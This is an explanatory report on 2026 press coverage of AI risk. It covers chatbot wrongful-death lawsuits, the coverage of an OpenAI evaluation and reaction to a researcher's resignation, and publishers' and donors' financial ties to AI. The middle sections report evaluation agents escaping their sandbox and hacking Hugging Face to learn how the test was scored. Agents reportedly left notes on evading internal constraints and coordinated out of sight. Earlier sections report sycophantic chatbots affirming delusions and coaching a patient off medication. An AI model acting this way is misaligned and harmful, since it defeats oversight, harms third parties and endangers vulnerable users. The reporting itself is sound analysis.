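On 30 January 2026 a San Francisco judge brought together 13 of the cases against OpenAI, including those over Adam Raine and Soelberg, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026). Superior Court of California's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) lists Brooks's suit among them. In August another judge approved a team of lawyers to lead the plaintiffs' side, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026).

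Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more suits on 16 October, one of them over the death of a 15-year-old. The parents of Bowen Wan, an Amazon engineer with epilepsy, alleged that GPT-4o had coached her to stop taking her seizure medication. OpenAI replied that she had used a model it had since discontinued, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*. The company had withdrawn GPT-4o from its consumer app on 13 February, the day after she reportedly died. The Times also obtained evidence independent of the complaint by interviewing Wan's neurologist, who said he would not have considered taking her off the drug.

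### Cause and frequency

OpenAI denied responsibility for Adam Raine's death. It argued in court that, to the extent the death could be attributed to any cause, the cause was his "misuse" and "unauthorized use" of ChatGPT. This defence is compatible with the company's earlier admission that its safeguards weaken in long conversations, since a known fault in a product need not have caused a particular death.

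Clinicians mostly avoided taking sides. Jonathan Singer, an expert on suicide prevention at Loyola University Chicago, told Hill that "it's rarely one thing". She also listed other pressures on Adam, including illness, medication and the isolation of studying online. Bradley Stein, a child psychiatrist, said chatbots could be "an incredible resource" for young people working through a problem but were "really stupid" at recognising when to pass them on to someone with more expertise. Hill also cited a survey of 1,006 students who used the companion app Replika, some of whom said it had ended their suicidal thoughts. Stories based on lawsuits will miss people whom chatbots have helped, because they seldom sue.

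There was little research on the question. In Psychiatric Times (2025), a group of clinicians reviewed reports of harm from chatbots, searching news stories as well as academic databases. They called their evidence "necessarily anecdotal" because nobody was monitoring such harm systematically. Readers who saw newspapers and clinicians citing each other might have overestimated the number of independent sources.

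The only large study of ChatGPT's users that the Times described was run by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. It followed 981 people for a month and found that those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This could be because heavy use makes people lonelier or because lonely people use ChatGPT more.

Some critics thought the coverage made a rare problem look common. *On ChatGPT Psychosis and LLM Sycophancy* said it had "all the hallmarks of a moral panic", arguing that any product with more than 100 million daily users will have some who suffer a first psychotic episode while using it. Another essay, *AI Is a Mass-Delusion Event*, called the stories "a cottage industry in themselves". But the first essay also argued that sycophancy was a real fault in the way companies train chatbots.

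By November 2025, the Times had found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them were hospitalized and three died. OpenAI, using a sample of conversations, had estimated that 0.07 percent of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, which would be 560,000 people. The Times count is a minimum because it includes only the cases its reporters could find. OpenAI's estimate is based on signs in text, and nobody knows how many of those people would have shown them without using ChatGPT. OpenAI's critics argued that it was understating the danger because studies suggest that between 5 and 15 percent of people may be prone to delusional thinking, though being prone to delusions is much more common than having one.

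The Times was mostly careful about how common these cases were, but less careful about their cause. Hill called conversations that preceded suicide or violence "rare" and gave the number of ChatGPT's users. The November investigation, however, opened by stating as fact that OpenAI had turned a dial and that this "inadvertently destabilises" some users' minds, a stronger claim than the evidence in the article supported.

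Like Paul Brodeur's articles on power lines, the chatbot stories collected striking cases from a very large population, but they also had a plausible mechanism, which his lacked. The transcripts show the chatbot agreeing with a delusion, and OpenAI's staff explained how it had become so agreeable. Better evidence of cause may already exist, because OpenAI tested HH on some users and not others, and a researcher could compare how often signs of distress appeared in each group. Only OpenAI has the records needed for that comparison, though the lawsuits could force it to hand them over.

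## July to October 2026: the Hugging Face break-in and an Anthropic researcher's resignation

In July 2026 OpenAI admitted that AI systems it was testing had broken into another company, Hugging Face. For five more weeks the public had little information beyond OpenAI's short account and a few leaks. In the chatbot cases, by contrast, reporters had the conversations but could not prove that the chatbots had caused the harm. In September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic with a warning that experts had been making for years, and television networks rushed to interview him.

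### Ten days in July

Hugging Face runs an online library of AI models that is popular with developers. *OpenAI Says Its A.I. Models Went Rogue and Attacked a Digital Library* (Conger, 2026), an article in The New York Times, reported that OpenAI had been testing how well two of its models, one of them unreleased, could carry out a cyberattack. The models were working as agents, taking a series of actions on their own to finish a task. The test was supposed to keep them off the internet, but they found a way out and broke into Hugging Face because they inferred that its library might hold clues about how to pass the test.

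Reuters, as quoted in Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, dated the start of the escape to 9 July and the attack to 11 July. Hugging Face stopped the attack two days after detecting it. On 16 July it published a notice about an "end to end" attack "by an autonomous AI agent", according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The company had reported the intrusion to law enforcement but did not know who was responsible.

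OpenAI did not know either. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, describes how the company found out. On the day of the notice, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face to ask whether it was affected. Three days later, OpenAI identified an attack on its own systems. On 20 July it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials, heard that Hugging Face had already done so, and realised the two incidents were the same.

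The next day OpenAI (2026) published a statement titled "OpenAI and Hugging Face partner to address security incident during model evaluation". The title did not indicate that OpenAI's own models were the intruders.

### The first stories

Fortune published Kahn and Forlini's *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out* (2026) on its website at 3:45 p.m. Eastern time that day, and Conger's story followed at 5:24. The Associated Press published a longer article on 23 July, which Broadband Breakfast ran as *OpenAI Says Rogue AI Models Broke Free From Human Control* (2026). In *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (2026), published in Time the next day, Booth asked experts and insiders what had to change.

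According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, the Wall Street Journal reported the same week that OpenAI had taken about ten days to tell Hugging Face whose models were responsible. The fullest accounts came on 26 August, when OpenAI and two outside research groups published their findings. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) covered them that day.

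| Story | Date | Lag from the attack, 11 July | Lag from Hugging Face's notice, 16 July | Lag from OpenAI's statement, 21 July |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fortune, by Kahn and Forlini | 21 July | 10 days | 5 days | Same day |
| The New York Times, by Conger | 21 July | 10 days | 5 days | Same day |
| Associated Press | 23 July | 12 days | 7 days | 2 days |
| Time, by Booth | 24 July | 13 days | 8 days | 3 days |
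| The Wall Street Journal, on OpenAI's delay | 21 to 26 July | 10 to 15 days | 5 to 10 days | 0 to 5 days |
| Fortune, on the August reports | 26 August | 46 days | 41 days | 36 days |

These lags are upper limits, because any of these outlets may have run a short item sooner. No reporter could have said who was responsible before 20 July, when OpenAI worked it out. The delay in the five days after Hugging Face's notice is harder to excuse, because the notice already described an AI agent attacking a company from start to finish, and trade reporters had picked it up by 20 July, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation*.

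But the notice came from a company that few general readers had heard of and that could not name the attacker. OpenAI's statement supplied a famous name and an explanation, and two large outlets published within hours. Every detail of the break-in in the opening of Conger's story comes from OpenAI's blog post. The post worked as an information subsidy even though it embarrassed OpenAI.

### Rogue models or a failed experiment

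Some critics objected to the word "rogue", which the Times and the Associated Press both put in their headlines. Johannes Klingebiel, a researcher at a media laboratory in Bavaria, said in Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* that instead of admitting they had "messed up" their experiment, the companies were saying "it went rogue, so it's not us to blame, it's the model."

His complaint has some merit. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI had reduced the models' guardrails for the test and had told them to pursue "advanced exploitation using complex attack paths". A reader who saw only a headline about rogue machines would not have learned that people had made those choices. Still, OpenAI had not asked the models to leave the test environment or attack another company, so "rogue" is partly accurate. Booth's headline in Time made the responsibility clearer by describing OpenAI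 as having lost control.

Conger wrote that the incident showed "science-fiction potential", and the Associated Press called it the kind of development "once seen only in science fiction". The Irish Times reprinted Conger's story as *OpenAI says two of its models went rogue* (2026) and repeated her comparison in its summary. Comparing the break-in to science fiction is a natural way to explain a strange event quickly, but it can also make the event seem less real.

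The Associated Press presented disagreement better than the stories of 2023 had, because it showed readers who held each view and why. It quoted Nate Soares, who co-wrote a book arguing that advanced AI would kill everyone and who called the break-in "a warning shot". It also quoted John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, who said that people had faced cyberattacks for as long as the internet had existed and that the same models could help with defence. The article also reported a suspicion that OpenAI gained from making its technology seem scarier.

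### What took until August

*AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026) described growing calls on 24 July for OpenAI to explain how the models had got out and why they had attacked. The Journal reported that the models appeared to have been active on the open internet for several days before anyone stopped them. Three people told Reuters that an agent had left notes, apparently for future versions of itself, on how to escape OpenAI's internal constraints. One of them said that earlier tests had found cases of disconnected monitoring systems. Reuters said it could not establish whether any of this was linked to the July attack.

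On 29 July OpenAI updated its statement, adding that it was working with METR and Redwood Research, two groups that study AI safety, on an outside assessment. Their analysis was 91 pages long, and OpenAI's own report was 37.

In July the public had read about two models. METR later found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had supposedly kept apart, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. Both figures can be right, because one model can run as many agents at once, but an attack by hundreds of cooperating agents is a different event from an escape by two programs.

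The explanation of the motive also changed. Kahn and Forlini's headline gave OpenAI's explanation at the time, that the models had hacked Hugging Face "in order to cheat on an evaluation". METR thought the agents mainly wanted to understand how the test's scoring worked, and cared less about stealing the answers.

The story was slow to develop mostly because OpenAI held the records and needed time to understand them. The Journal and Reuters got ahead of the official account by finding people who knew more than OpenAI had published. Their success supports the argument that reporters covering loss of control need sources inside the companies. METR and Redwood were working with OpenAI and probably also depended on it for access to the evidence.

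Quick coverage did not cause general alarm. In the last week of July, Platformer was writing about the people who still dismissed AI risk, and the post that made the danger a national subject came 48 days after OpenAI's admission.

### Coxon's post

Coxon wrote on X, "I resigned from Anthropic today." Newton (2026) recalls in *The AI safety vibe shift* that the post appeared on Monday 7 September, moments before he sent out an edition of his newsletter, Platformer. A Times essay translated by the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3 gives the date as 8 September, possibly because of time zones. By 10 September the post had 159 million views, though X counts how often it displays a post, not how many people read it.

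Coxon wrote that he had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic researching pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model, in which it learns from an enormous amount of text. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, an essay in the British magazine Prospect, Ball also quotes him as writing that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", and that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the ...".

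That last sentence is a claim about what Coxon's colleagues think, which a reporter can check by asking them. Evan Hubinger, who was still at Anthropic, put the chance that AI would wipe out humanity within a decade at more than 10 percent. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told CNN's Anderson Cooper that he agreed with Coxon far more than he disagreed, but that the chance of disaster was not that high. So at least some of the people building AI held roughly the view Coxon described, but reporters could not use his post or Hubinger's figure to test whether that view was right.

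### Why this warning spread

In his last column for the Times, after nine years as its technology columnist, Kevin Roose wrote that Coxon's post had achieved what years of worried essays and AI summits had not, though experts had long made the same argument. He attributed this to timing, since the post came days after new revelations about the swarm of agents that had attacked Hugging Face, when people were already growing more worried about AI. Infobae published the column in Spanish as *El mundo está hablando de los peligros de la IA* (2026), and the Polish site Interia ran a fuller version.

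Kommersant's survey of the world's press, *Огромные команды с гигантскими бюджетами работают над уничтожением человечества*, quoted a commentator in the German magazine Der Spiegel who wrote that six months earlier he would probably have dismissed the warnings as publicity through fear. He had changed his mind because AI agents had carried out illegal attacks that nobody controlled, and independent experts had documented them.

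The Times essay compares Coxon's post with "Something Big Is Happening", a warning that the AI entrepreneur Matt Shumer had published about six months earlier. Shumer's warning also went viral but did not set off a comparable debate about extinction. The most obvious change between the two was the break-in, which fits Downs's idea that the public becomes alarmed only after a dramatic event.

Coxon was also a more convincing messenger than the companies. Newton had written that same Monday about a weekend of worried blog posts from OpenAI and listed reasons people distrust such warnings, including the suspicion that the companies are marketing their products or trying to shape regulation in their favour. A researcher who has just given up his job is less open to those suspicions. But Geoffrey Hinton, who was far more famous, had done the same in 2023, so the resignation cannot explain the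 difference by itself.

The story got coverage partly because it was easy to report. A resignation is a news event, the post was short enough to quote, and Coxon was willing to appear on television. In a September column for Fox News, which the Argentine site Formosa Deportiva carried in Spanish, the media critic Howard Kurtz called him an expert in sound bites. Coxon asked the audience of one interview to imagine a million drones suddenly switching on around the world.

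Bennett's indexing does not explain how the surge began, because Newton was reporting 159 million views two days before Amodei published his own essay on 12 September calling for a slower pace. It better explains why the subject stayed in the news, because powerful people then quickly divided over it. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported some of Amodei's ideas, while Jensen Huang, head of the chip maker Nvidia, told the public not to worry. President Trump called the fear of losing control of AI a hoax, and Barack Obama urged Democratic candidates to make regulating AI a central issue.

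Roose wrote that he had worried about the pace of AI for years, as Amodei and Altman had, and that the response to Coxon had encouraged him, so he was not a neutral judge of these events.

### How the press covered it

Television responded first. Coxon told Bret Baier of Fox News that he saw very intelligent AI systems and strong evidence that nobody knew how to control them. He told Ari Melber of MS NOW that it could be "lights out" for humanity. On 9 September Hinton appeared on the BBC's *Newsnight* and called Hubinger's estimate "not unreasonable". Ball complains that the presenter, Victoria Derbyshire, could only reply, "Wow. Oh my god."

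The newspapers did more to test the warnings. In a passage that Kommersant relayed, the Journal examined the conflict between money and safety. It noted that Anthropic and OpenAI were both close to going public at valuations in the trillions of dollars, and that Chinese competition had raised the stakes. It also argued that some employees' alarm was itself evidence that the risks could be colossal. That argument is weak on its own, since frightened staff may be wrong, but their alarm is a good reason for a reporter to ask what they have seen. In another passage, which Kurtz quoted, the Journal described disasters short of extinction, such as cyberattacks that bring down power grids or banks.

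The Times published opinion essays for and against alarm. Nearly 1,000 readers also sent the paper questions, and Cade Metz, Dylan Freedman and K. R. Callaway replied in an article that the Greek site Enikos summarised. Asked whether AI could destroy humanity, they wrote that people who warn of extinction often give few concrete examples of how it would happen. They said that someone might use AI to help develop a biological weapon, or that governments and companies might connect AI to so much essential infrastructure that it could cause a war. They called such scenarios extremely hypothetical and said that the biological danger seemed smaller than some public warnings suggested.

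Unlike Metz's 2023 story about Hinton, this article gave reasons for its scepticism. Its writers also doubted promises that AI would cure cancer and end hunger, which they described as only words for now.

In one answer, the three reporters said that people could switch off a misbehaving agent like any other program. That works only once somebody notices, and the agents in July appear to have been on the internet for days before anyone stopped them. Metz and his colleagues made this point themselves when they cited the Hugging Face case in answer to another question, about emergency shutdown switches. According to the Greek summary, they added that OpenAI's researchers had needed months to realise what had happened. The delay for Hugging Face was nine days, so the remark may refer to other organisations that the agents had breached.

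The Times essay that Antena 3 translated described Coxon as the latest in a line of people who had predicted disaster over climate, Covid and much else, then compared some forecasts about AI with what had happened. Progress in mathematics and programming had come faster than most forecasters expected, but forecasts about the wider world had been less accurate. A decade after Hinton predicted that AI would end radiology as a profession, the US had more radiologists than ever. Amodei had said in 2025 that unemployment might reach 20 percent within a few years, and it was still low, although that period was not yet over.

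The essay suggested that forecasts are reliable in systems governed by rules but unreliable where bureaucracy, materials and politics interfere, and that this probably applies to predicted disasters too. It still raised concerns about harm short of extinction. As an example, it said AI had played a part in choosing a primary school in Iran as the target of an attack that killed more than a hundred pupils.

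Time put the subject on its October cover as "The AI Tipping Point", and a dispute followed over the funding behind it.

### Did reporters have any evidence?

The angriest criticism came from Karl Bode, an independent technology writer. In *Lazy Journalism At The 'End Of The World'*, published on 24 September, Bode (2026) said that Coxon and others offered "zero evidence" that software was about to become conscious and kill everyone. He objected to the Times telling listeners that Coxon was engaged in a "rebellion" that would "change everything", and noted that Coxon had worked at Anthropic for only four months. Bode argued that the panic helped companies exaggerate what their software can do and win protective laws, and gave the press a story that drew clicks without challenging anyone rich.

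Bode is right that Coxon's post gave no evidence that AI could kill everyone. A newspaper that reports an insider's fear should say when he offers no evidence for it, and should not treat his job title as a substitute for an argument. But Coxon does not seem to have made the claim that Bode attacked. The passages that Ball and Newton quote don't mention conscious software, and the Times told its readers that agents have no independent will. The four months also leave out Coxon's time at OpenAI.

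Bode himself says that recent hacks by AI agents prompted the post. The August reports documented agents that acted against their makers' intentions. That behavior is good evidence for loss-of-control risk but weak evidence for extinction risk, because an attack on one company's servers is far from a threat to human survival. Coverage that moved from the first risk to the second without pointing out the difference deserved Bode's criticism.

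He also said that nothing had changed, and that no law had passed or would. That was hasty, only 17 days after the post. By then the heads of rival companies had backed Amodei's proposal to let outside evaluators work inside their laboratories. Their promises are voluntary, and reporters will have to check whether the companies keep them.

After Coxon said on Fox News that Trump was good at making deals, Bode complained that no journalist had asked Coxon how he voted. Readers would have learned something about Coxon from the answer, but not whether his former colleagues are afraid.

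### Did the industry invent the story?

Ball made the complaint more carefully, arguing that the AI industry had imposed the story of extinction on everyone else by drawing on old tales about intelligent machines and presenting its engineers as geniuses whose work outsiders could not understand. He said reporters assumed that the people who make the technology must know best, so they hardly asked where the claims came from. He cited Emily Bender, the linguist who had criticised the 2023 warnings, on "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle".

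His own examples count against part of this argument, though the industry could still profit from a warning it did not invent. He traces the warning to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, to Stephen Hawking, and to Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, none of whom ran an AI company. Roose similarly wrote in his farewell column that many of the people now raising the alarm had done so long before they had products to sell.

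But Ball's question about expertise is still a good one. Knowing how to train a model does not make somebody an expert on wars, epidemics or power grids, and extinction would have to come about through something of that kind. A column in The Indian Express, which Kommersant also quoted, said of Hubinger's estimate that no empirical method could produce the probability of extinction by an intelligence that does not yet exist. Reporters who repeated "more than 10 percent" without saying how Hubinger reached it made a guess look like a measurement.

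Roose's column also suggests how covering a beat can shape a reporter's trust in the people on it. He wrote that he had talked to hundreds of AI researchers and executives over ten years, and that the great majority were reasonable people acting in good faith. He may well be right. He also wrote that such a small and closed group should not decide humanity's future alone. Dorothy Nelkin had found that space reporters were similarly close to NASA.

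In Washington, David Sacks, a technology investor who chairs the president's science and technology council, also accused Anthropic and OpenAI of pretending that they wanted to slow down purely for the public good. He said they faced enormous liability if their products enabled a damaging cyberattack. But fear of liability could make a company honestly cautious, and Sacks belonged to an administration that wanted AI to move faster.

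### Did extinction crowd out smaller dangers?

Josh Marshall, the founder of the news site Talking Points Memo, called extinction a distraction whether or not it was possible. "We're now flooded with articles about the threat of AI," he wrote on the site on 11 September in *Monitoring the AI Apocalypse*. He argued that the subject drew people into disputes about exactly how a chatbot would make a deadly germ, while they neglected the many dangers that would not kill everyone. He compared the lack of oversight to handing the atomic bomb project to private companies and promising a trillion dollars to whoever finished first.

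This argument is better than the 2023 version because Marshall did not claim that the fear was fake or that only present harms mattered. The coverage partly counters it. The Journal wrote about cyberattacks on banks and power grids, the Times answered readers' questions about jobs, water and bank accounts, and the opinion essay that provoked Marshall was largely about legislation. Without a count of articles, nobody can say how much space each subject received.

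Other writers on the left drew the opposite conclusion. Futrelle (2026) wrote in *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* (The Nation, 14 September) that the recent reports should make readers afraid and that governments should regulate aggressively.

### Can reporters judge the threat?

Kurtz wrote that the journalists covering AI have little idea how serious the danger is, and he wondered how people who report on everything from politics to war could know when the technology companies themselves disagree. He thought the sheer volume of stories had created a sense of imminent crisis, though he did not accuse most of the press of joining the pessimists.

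Kurtz had said much the same a year earlier. *Apocalypse Now?* (Kurtz, 2025) mocked two essays from the opinion pages, Stephen Witt's "The A.I. Prompt That Could End the World" in the Times and a Washington Post essay that asked whether AI would destroy us. Kurtz granted that Witt had balanced a frightened scientist with an optimistic one, but guessed that readers would remember the frightened one. By September 2026 his tone had softened a little. He wrote that the Hugging Face attack showed the problem was more than theoretical and that some federal regulation seemed necessary, though he was not losing sleep yet.

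Kurtz is right that a reporter cannot work out the probability of human extinction. Nobody else can either, and reporters can do useful work without it. The Journal established how long OpenAI had taken to tell Hugging Face the truth, and the Times essay compared old predictions with later facts. Kurtz's argument applies much better to television interviews, where a host with five minutes and no documents can do little more than express astonishment.

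Linehan's (2026) Irish Times column, *Who should we believe on the AI apocalypse?*, called the coverage "uncomfortably short on answers". This is partly because the experts do not have the answers either. But the press could have asked narrower questions, such as what would count as evidence that Coxon was wrong.

### Was the alarm partisan?

An essay in Blaze Media, a conservative outlet, accused the Times of partisan and hysterical reporting on AI. It was online by 8 September, so it was not a response to the coverage of Coxon. Its writer, the retired technology entrepreneur Bernice Harvey, compared the paper's tone to its coverage of Iraq's supposed weapons of mass destruction. She said the Times favoured limits on chip sales to China, presented Amodei as a champion of safety, and lent respectability to effective altruists and rationalists, the communities in which many extinction warnings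 began. She also wrote that the paper was silent on consumer protection, monopoly and the enforcement of existing law.

The last charge is wrong. The paper's investigations of chatbots and suicide were about consumer protection, and they followed lawsuits under existing law. Harvey also names no article, so readers cannot check what she found hysterical. In a reply to its readers, the Times called extinction scenarios extremely hypothetical, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that it treats AI as a doomsday device.

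She has a stronger case about the movement behind many of the warnings, whose funding the Times had barely examined in 2023. Reactions to the alarm did not split neatly by party. Trump dismissed it and Obama took it up, but Coxon made his case on Fox News and complimented Trump. A Republican introduced the Senate's main bill to protect AI whistleblowers.

### Whether the attention lasted

On 20 November, 74 days after Coxon's post, The New Yorker's radio programme devoted an episode to AI. WNYC's *Kevin Roose on a Year of A.I. Boom and Backlash* says that in 2026 "fears of job loss, economic collapse, and even human extinction were discussed constantly". By then the new burst of extinction warnings had lasted about as long as the one in 2023, which ran for about 75 days from the pause letter to Time's "End of Humanity" cover.

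However, the description covers the whole year, and its account of recent weeks is mostly about other things. Anthropic had sold shares to the public and become one of the largest companies in the world. A spy scandal had disrupted the industry's most important hardware supplier. Opposition to data centres, the buildings that house AI's computers, had been a key issue in the midterm elections. On 4 December NPR discussed Nvidia in WXXI News' *Looking back at a rocky week for NVIDIA* (2026). AI was still in the news, but more often as a story about money and land than as a threat to human survival. Two programme descriptions are thin evidence for a trend, and nobody has yet published a count of articles for the autumn.

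By December Roose, the columnist who wrote several of the Times's main stories about AI risk, had left the paper. He had a new podcast about AI, made with NPR, and was a contributing writer at The Atlantic. His book on the race to build superintelligence was out.

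## Who pays: publishers' deals with AI companies and donor-funded AI reporters

The New York Times was suing OpenAI throughout its reporting on the company's staff agreements, the deaths linked to its chatbot and the Hugging Face break-in. Time, The Washington Post and The Atlantic signed agreements that let OpenAI use their articles. In some newsrooms, donors who worry about AI pay the salaries of reporters who cover it. Some critics say a publisher that takes an AI company's money might go easy on it, while others say one that is suing the company, or relies on donors who fear the technology, might be too harsh.

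### Lawsuits and licences

AI companies train language models on journalism, and their chatbots fetch recent articles to answer questions about the news. In June 2024 NPR's Bobby Allyn told Bennett and Hudgins (2024) of the PBS News Hour that publishers were choosing between making deals with the companies and suing them.

The Times has both sued AI companies and licensed its articles to one. On 27 December 2023 it sued OpenAI and its partner Microsoft, claiming that they had copied millions of its articles to build competing products. OpenAI argues that the copying is fair use, which US copyright law allows without permission. The Times later sued Perplexity, an AI search company. In a June 2026 speech, published as *New York Times publisher A. G. Sulzberger on why (and how) news*, Sulzberger said the OpenAI case had cost more than $20 million. The Times licensed its articles to Amazon in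 May 2025, and The Wall Street Journal later reported a price of $20 million to $25 million a year, so one year of fees would roughly cover the cost of the OpenAI case up to June 2026.

| Publisher | AI company | Deal announced | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Atlantic | OpenAI | 29 May 2024 | Undisclosed |
| Vox Media | OpenAI | 29 May 2024 | Undisclosed |
| Time | OpenAI | 27 June 2024 | Undisclosed |
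| The Washington Post | OpenAI | 22 April 2025 | Undisclosed |
| The New York Times | Amazon | 29 May 2025 | Reportedly $20–25 million a year |

The total is probably small by the industry's standards. Sulzberger estimated that less than half of 1 percent of private AI investment in the US goes to paying for the work that AI companies use. That investment reached nearly $350 billion in 2025, which would put the total below about $1.75 billion. He based the estimate on the few deals whose size the press had reported, and he has an obvious interest in a low figure.

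The outlets commonly tell readers about these ties. Kevin Roose's 2024 story on the OpenAI whistleblowers mentioned the lawsuit, and Time, The Atlantic and the Post have added notes about their agreements to articles on OpenAI. The notes don't give the size of OpenAI's payments, so a reader can't tell whether they are trivial or keep the publication in business. Reporters may soon have a personal stake too. In November 2026, journalists at Reuters wanted a share of what it earns from selling stories to AI companies, according to *Reuters Sells Its Stories to AI Companies* (Shah, 2026).

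Vox Media announced its deal with OpenAI a week after Vox published Kelsey Piper's second article on OpenAI's exit agreements. The two companies were presumably negotiating while she was reporting, but the pending deal did not stop either article. Nobody outside the newsroom would know if a signed deal had discouraged someone from starting another investigation.

### Owners with stakes in AI

Jeff Bezos, the founder and executive chairman of Amazon, bought the Post in 2013. Amazon had invested $8 billion in Anthropic by the end of 2024, and a year later the Times reported that Bezos would help run a new AI company, Project Prometheus. Marc Benioff, who bought Time with his wife in 2018, is chief executive of Salesforce, which sells AI software to businesses and has also invested in Anthropic.

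Time has a contract with OpenAI and an owner whose company has backed OpenAI's main rival. These interests conflict when a story compares the two companies, but both interests could favour an optimistic view of the industry.

Bezos intervened in the Post's opinion section in February 2025, when he announced that it would write every day in support of personal liberties and free markets. An editor following that instruction might run fewer calls for strict AI regulation, although the section still published an essay later that year asking whether AI would destroy humanity. The news pages show less sign of his interests. Vicsek and colleagues found that the Post's AI articles from the year before ChatGPT, when Bezos had owned the paper for eight years, were more critical than those in the other two newspapers they studied.

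OpenAI bought TBPN, a daily technology talk show, in April 2026. Semafor's *OpenAI's talk show acquisition points to the industry's image problem* (2026) described TBPN as "a few guys with a YouTube channel and an X account" and put the reported price in the "low hundreds of millions" of dollars.

### The publisher's speech

In a speech on 1 June 2026 at the World News Media Congress in Marseille, Sulzberger, the publisher of the Times, accused AI companies of "a brazen theft of intellectual property". He said the old arrangement between publishers and technology companies was lopsided but workable, because search engines took most of the advertising money but sent readers in return. Chatbots answer users' questions themselves. Sulzberger cited a study that found rival AI models send readers to publishers at a rate 96 percent lower than Google's search engine, and said traffic to the largest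 newspapers had fallen by more than 45 percent on average in four years.

This affects coverage of AI's dangers because investigations are expensive and depend on that income. Sulzberger said the Times spent more than $2 billion on its journalism in 2025, and that most publishers expect no significant income from AI companies. He also said few newsrooms could afford lawsuits. He mentioned larger questions, such as whether AI might help someone carry out a biological attack and whether people could control it, but then set them aside to talk about the news business.

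The Times's publisher also criticized Anthropic, saying that the company, "often held up for its commitment to ethical AI development", was unwilling to pay for the journalism it used. He therefore has a financial grievance against a company whose chief executive, according to the Blaze Media essay, his paper promotes as a champion of safety.

Few newsrooms reported the speech. The Nation's *Why Aren’t Newsrooms Covering This AI Speech?* found articles in Le Monde, Variety and Press Gazette, and excerpts on The Seattle Times's opinion page. The New York Times published nothing in its news, business or opinion sections, although its business side issued the text as a press release. The article blamed newsrooms' old habit of almost never reporting on themselves or their competitors.

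That explanation is plausible but incomplete, because the Times did report its own lawsuit the day it filed. A speech to fellow publishers is much easier to ignore than a lawsuit, which is a news event with a defendant who must answer. The Nation also had a reason to want more coverage, since its article spoke for Covering Climate Now, a journalism project that welcomed Sulzberger's invitation to collaborate. Still, readers of the biggest US papers would have learned little there about the speech, in which a leading publisher described his industry's financial conflict with the companies it covers.

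### How the Tarbell Center works

The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism is a nonprofit that funds reporters. Tarbell Center's *Fellowship* describes a one-year programme in which journalists and subject experts spend three months learning about AI and journalism, with graded assignments and a week-long summit, and then nine months as full-time reporters in a newsroom. Time, CBS News and MIT Technology Review have hosted fellows. A placement can continue for another year.

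Pay for fellows at the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism has risen quickly. The center offered up to $50,000 for placements starting in September 2025. *Applications for the 2026 Tarbell Fellowship are open* (Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, 2025) gives a higher range of $60,000 to $80,000. Fellows starting in September 2027 will receive $75,000 to $120,000, and senior fellows, who need at least seven years' experience, will earn up to $135,000.

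In Gandy's terms this is an unusually large information subsidy, because Tarbell offers a newsroom a trained reporter for most of a year, while a press office offers a ready-made story. For the fellowships that begin in 2027, applicants take a work test and an interview with Tarbell before they interview with newsrooms, so editors choose from people who have already satisfied Tarbell.

Tarbell may now pay a noticeable share of the journalists who specialise in AI. In early 2025 Shakeel Hashim, who edits Tarbell's own publication, Transformer, estimated that only about 20 journalists worldwide covered AI full-time and roughly 100 part-time. By November 2026 Tarbell had 24 working fellows, according to amuse on X, a partisan newsletter hostile to the centre. Hashim's estimate was a guess, and his employer wanted more AI reporters. Newsrooms have probably hired more since.

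Tarbell also gives grants for individual projects. One round offered $1,000 to $20,000 to freelancers and staff reporters anywhere in the world (Roush, 2026, *Tarbell Center offering grants for AI reporting*). Its six subjects included the leading AI companies, AI in government and the armed forces, effects on workers, and developments in China. The judges include Casey Newton of Platformer, Hashim, and an editor at The Wall Street Journal, according to Creative Writing News, a website that lists opportunities for writers.

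Tarbell promises grant recipients complete control over their reporting and says donors have no influence on editorial decisions. Its mission statement on Idealist, a nonprofit jobs website, includes "ensuring editorial independence". According to amuse on X, Tarbell also takes no money from the leading AI laboratories and requires host newsrooms to disclose a fellowship on the reporter's author page.

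### The donors and what they want

Manifund's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*, an entry in a database of AI safety grants, lists 17 grants to the centre worth $25,993,457 between 2022 and 2026. Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker that the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna built, gave 89 percent of the money. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, gave 8 percent, and the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 letter calling for a pause, gave $150,000, or less than 1 percent. If the figures in amuse on X are right, Coefficient gave $16.8 million, nearly two-thirds of the total, in February 2026. Those figures add up exactly to Manifund's total for Coefficient.

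The true total may be higher, because Manifund's list of 11 funders doesn't include Longview Philanthropy. According to amuse on X, Tarbell names Longview among the donors that have given at least $1 million. Tarbell's recorded income over five years is perhaps a quarter of the price of OpenAI's talk show, even on the lowest reading of "low hundreds of millions".

Coefficient, formerly Open Philanthropy, has been open about its purpose, which goes beyond adding technology reporters. It recommended an early grant of $575,000 for the fellowship under its programme for "growing and empowering the community of people focused on global catastrophic risk reduction".

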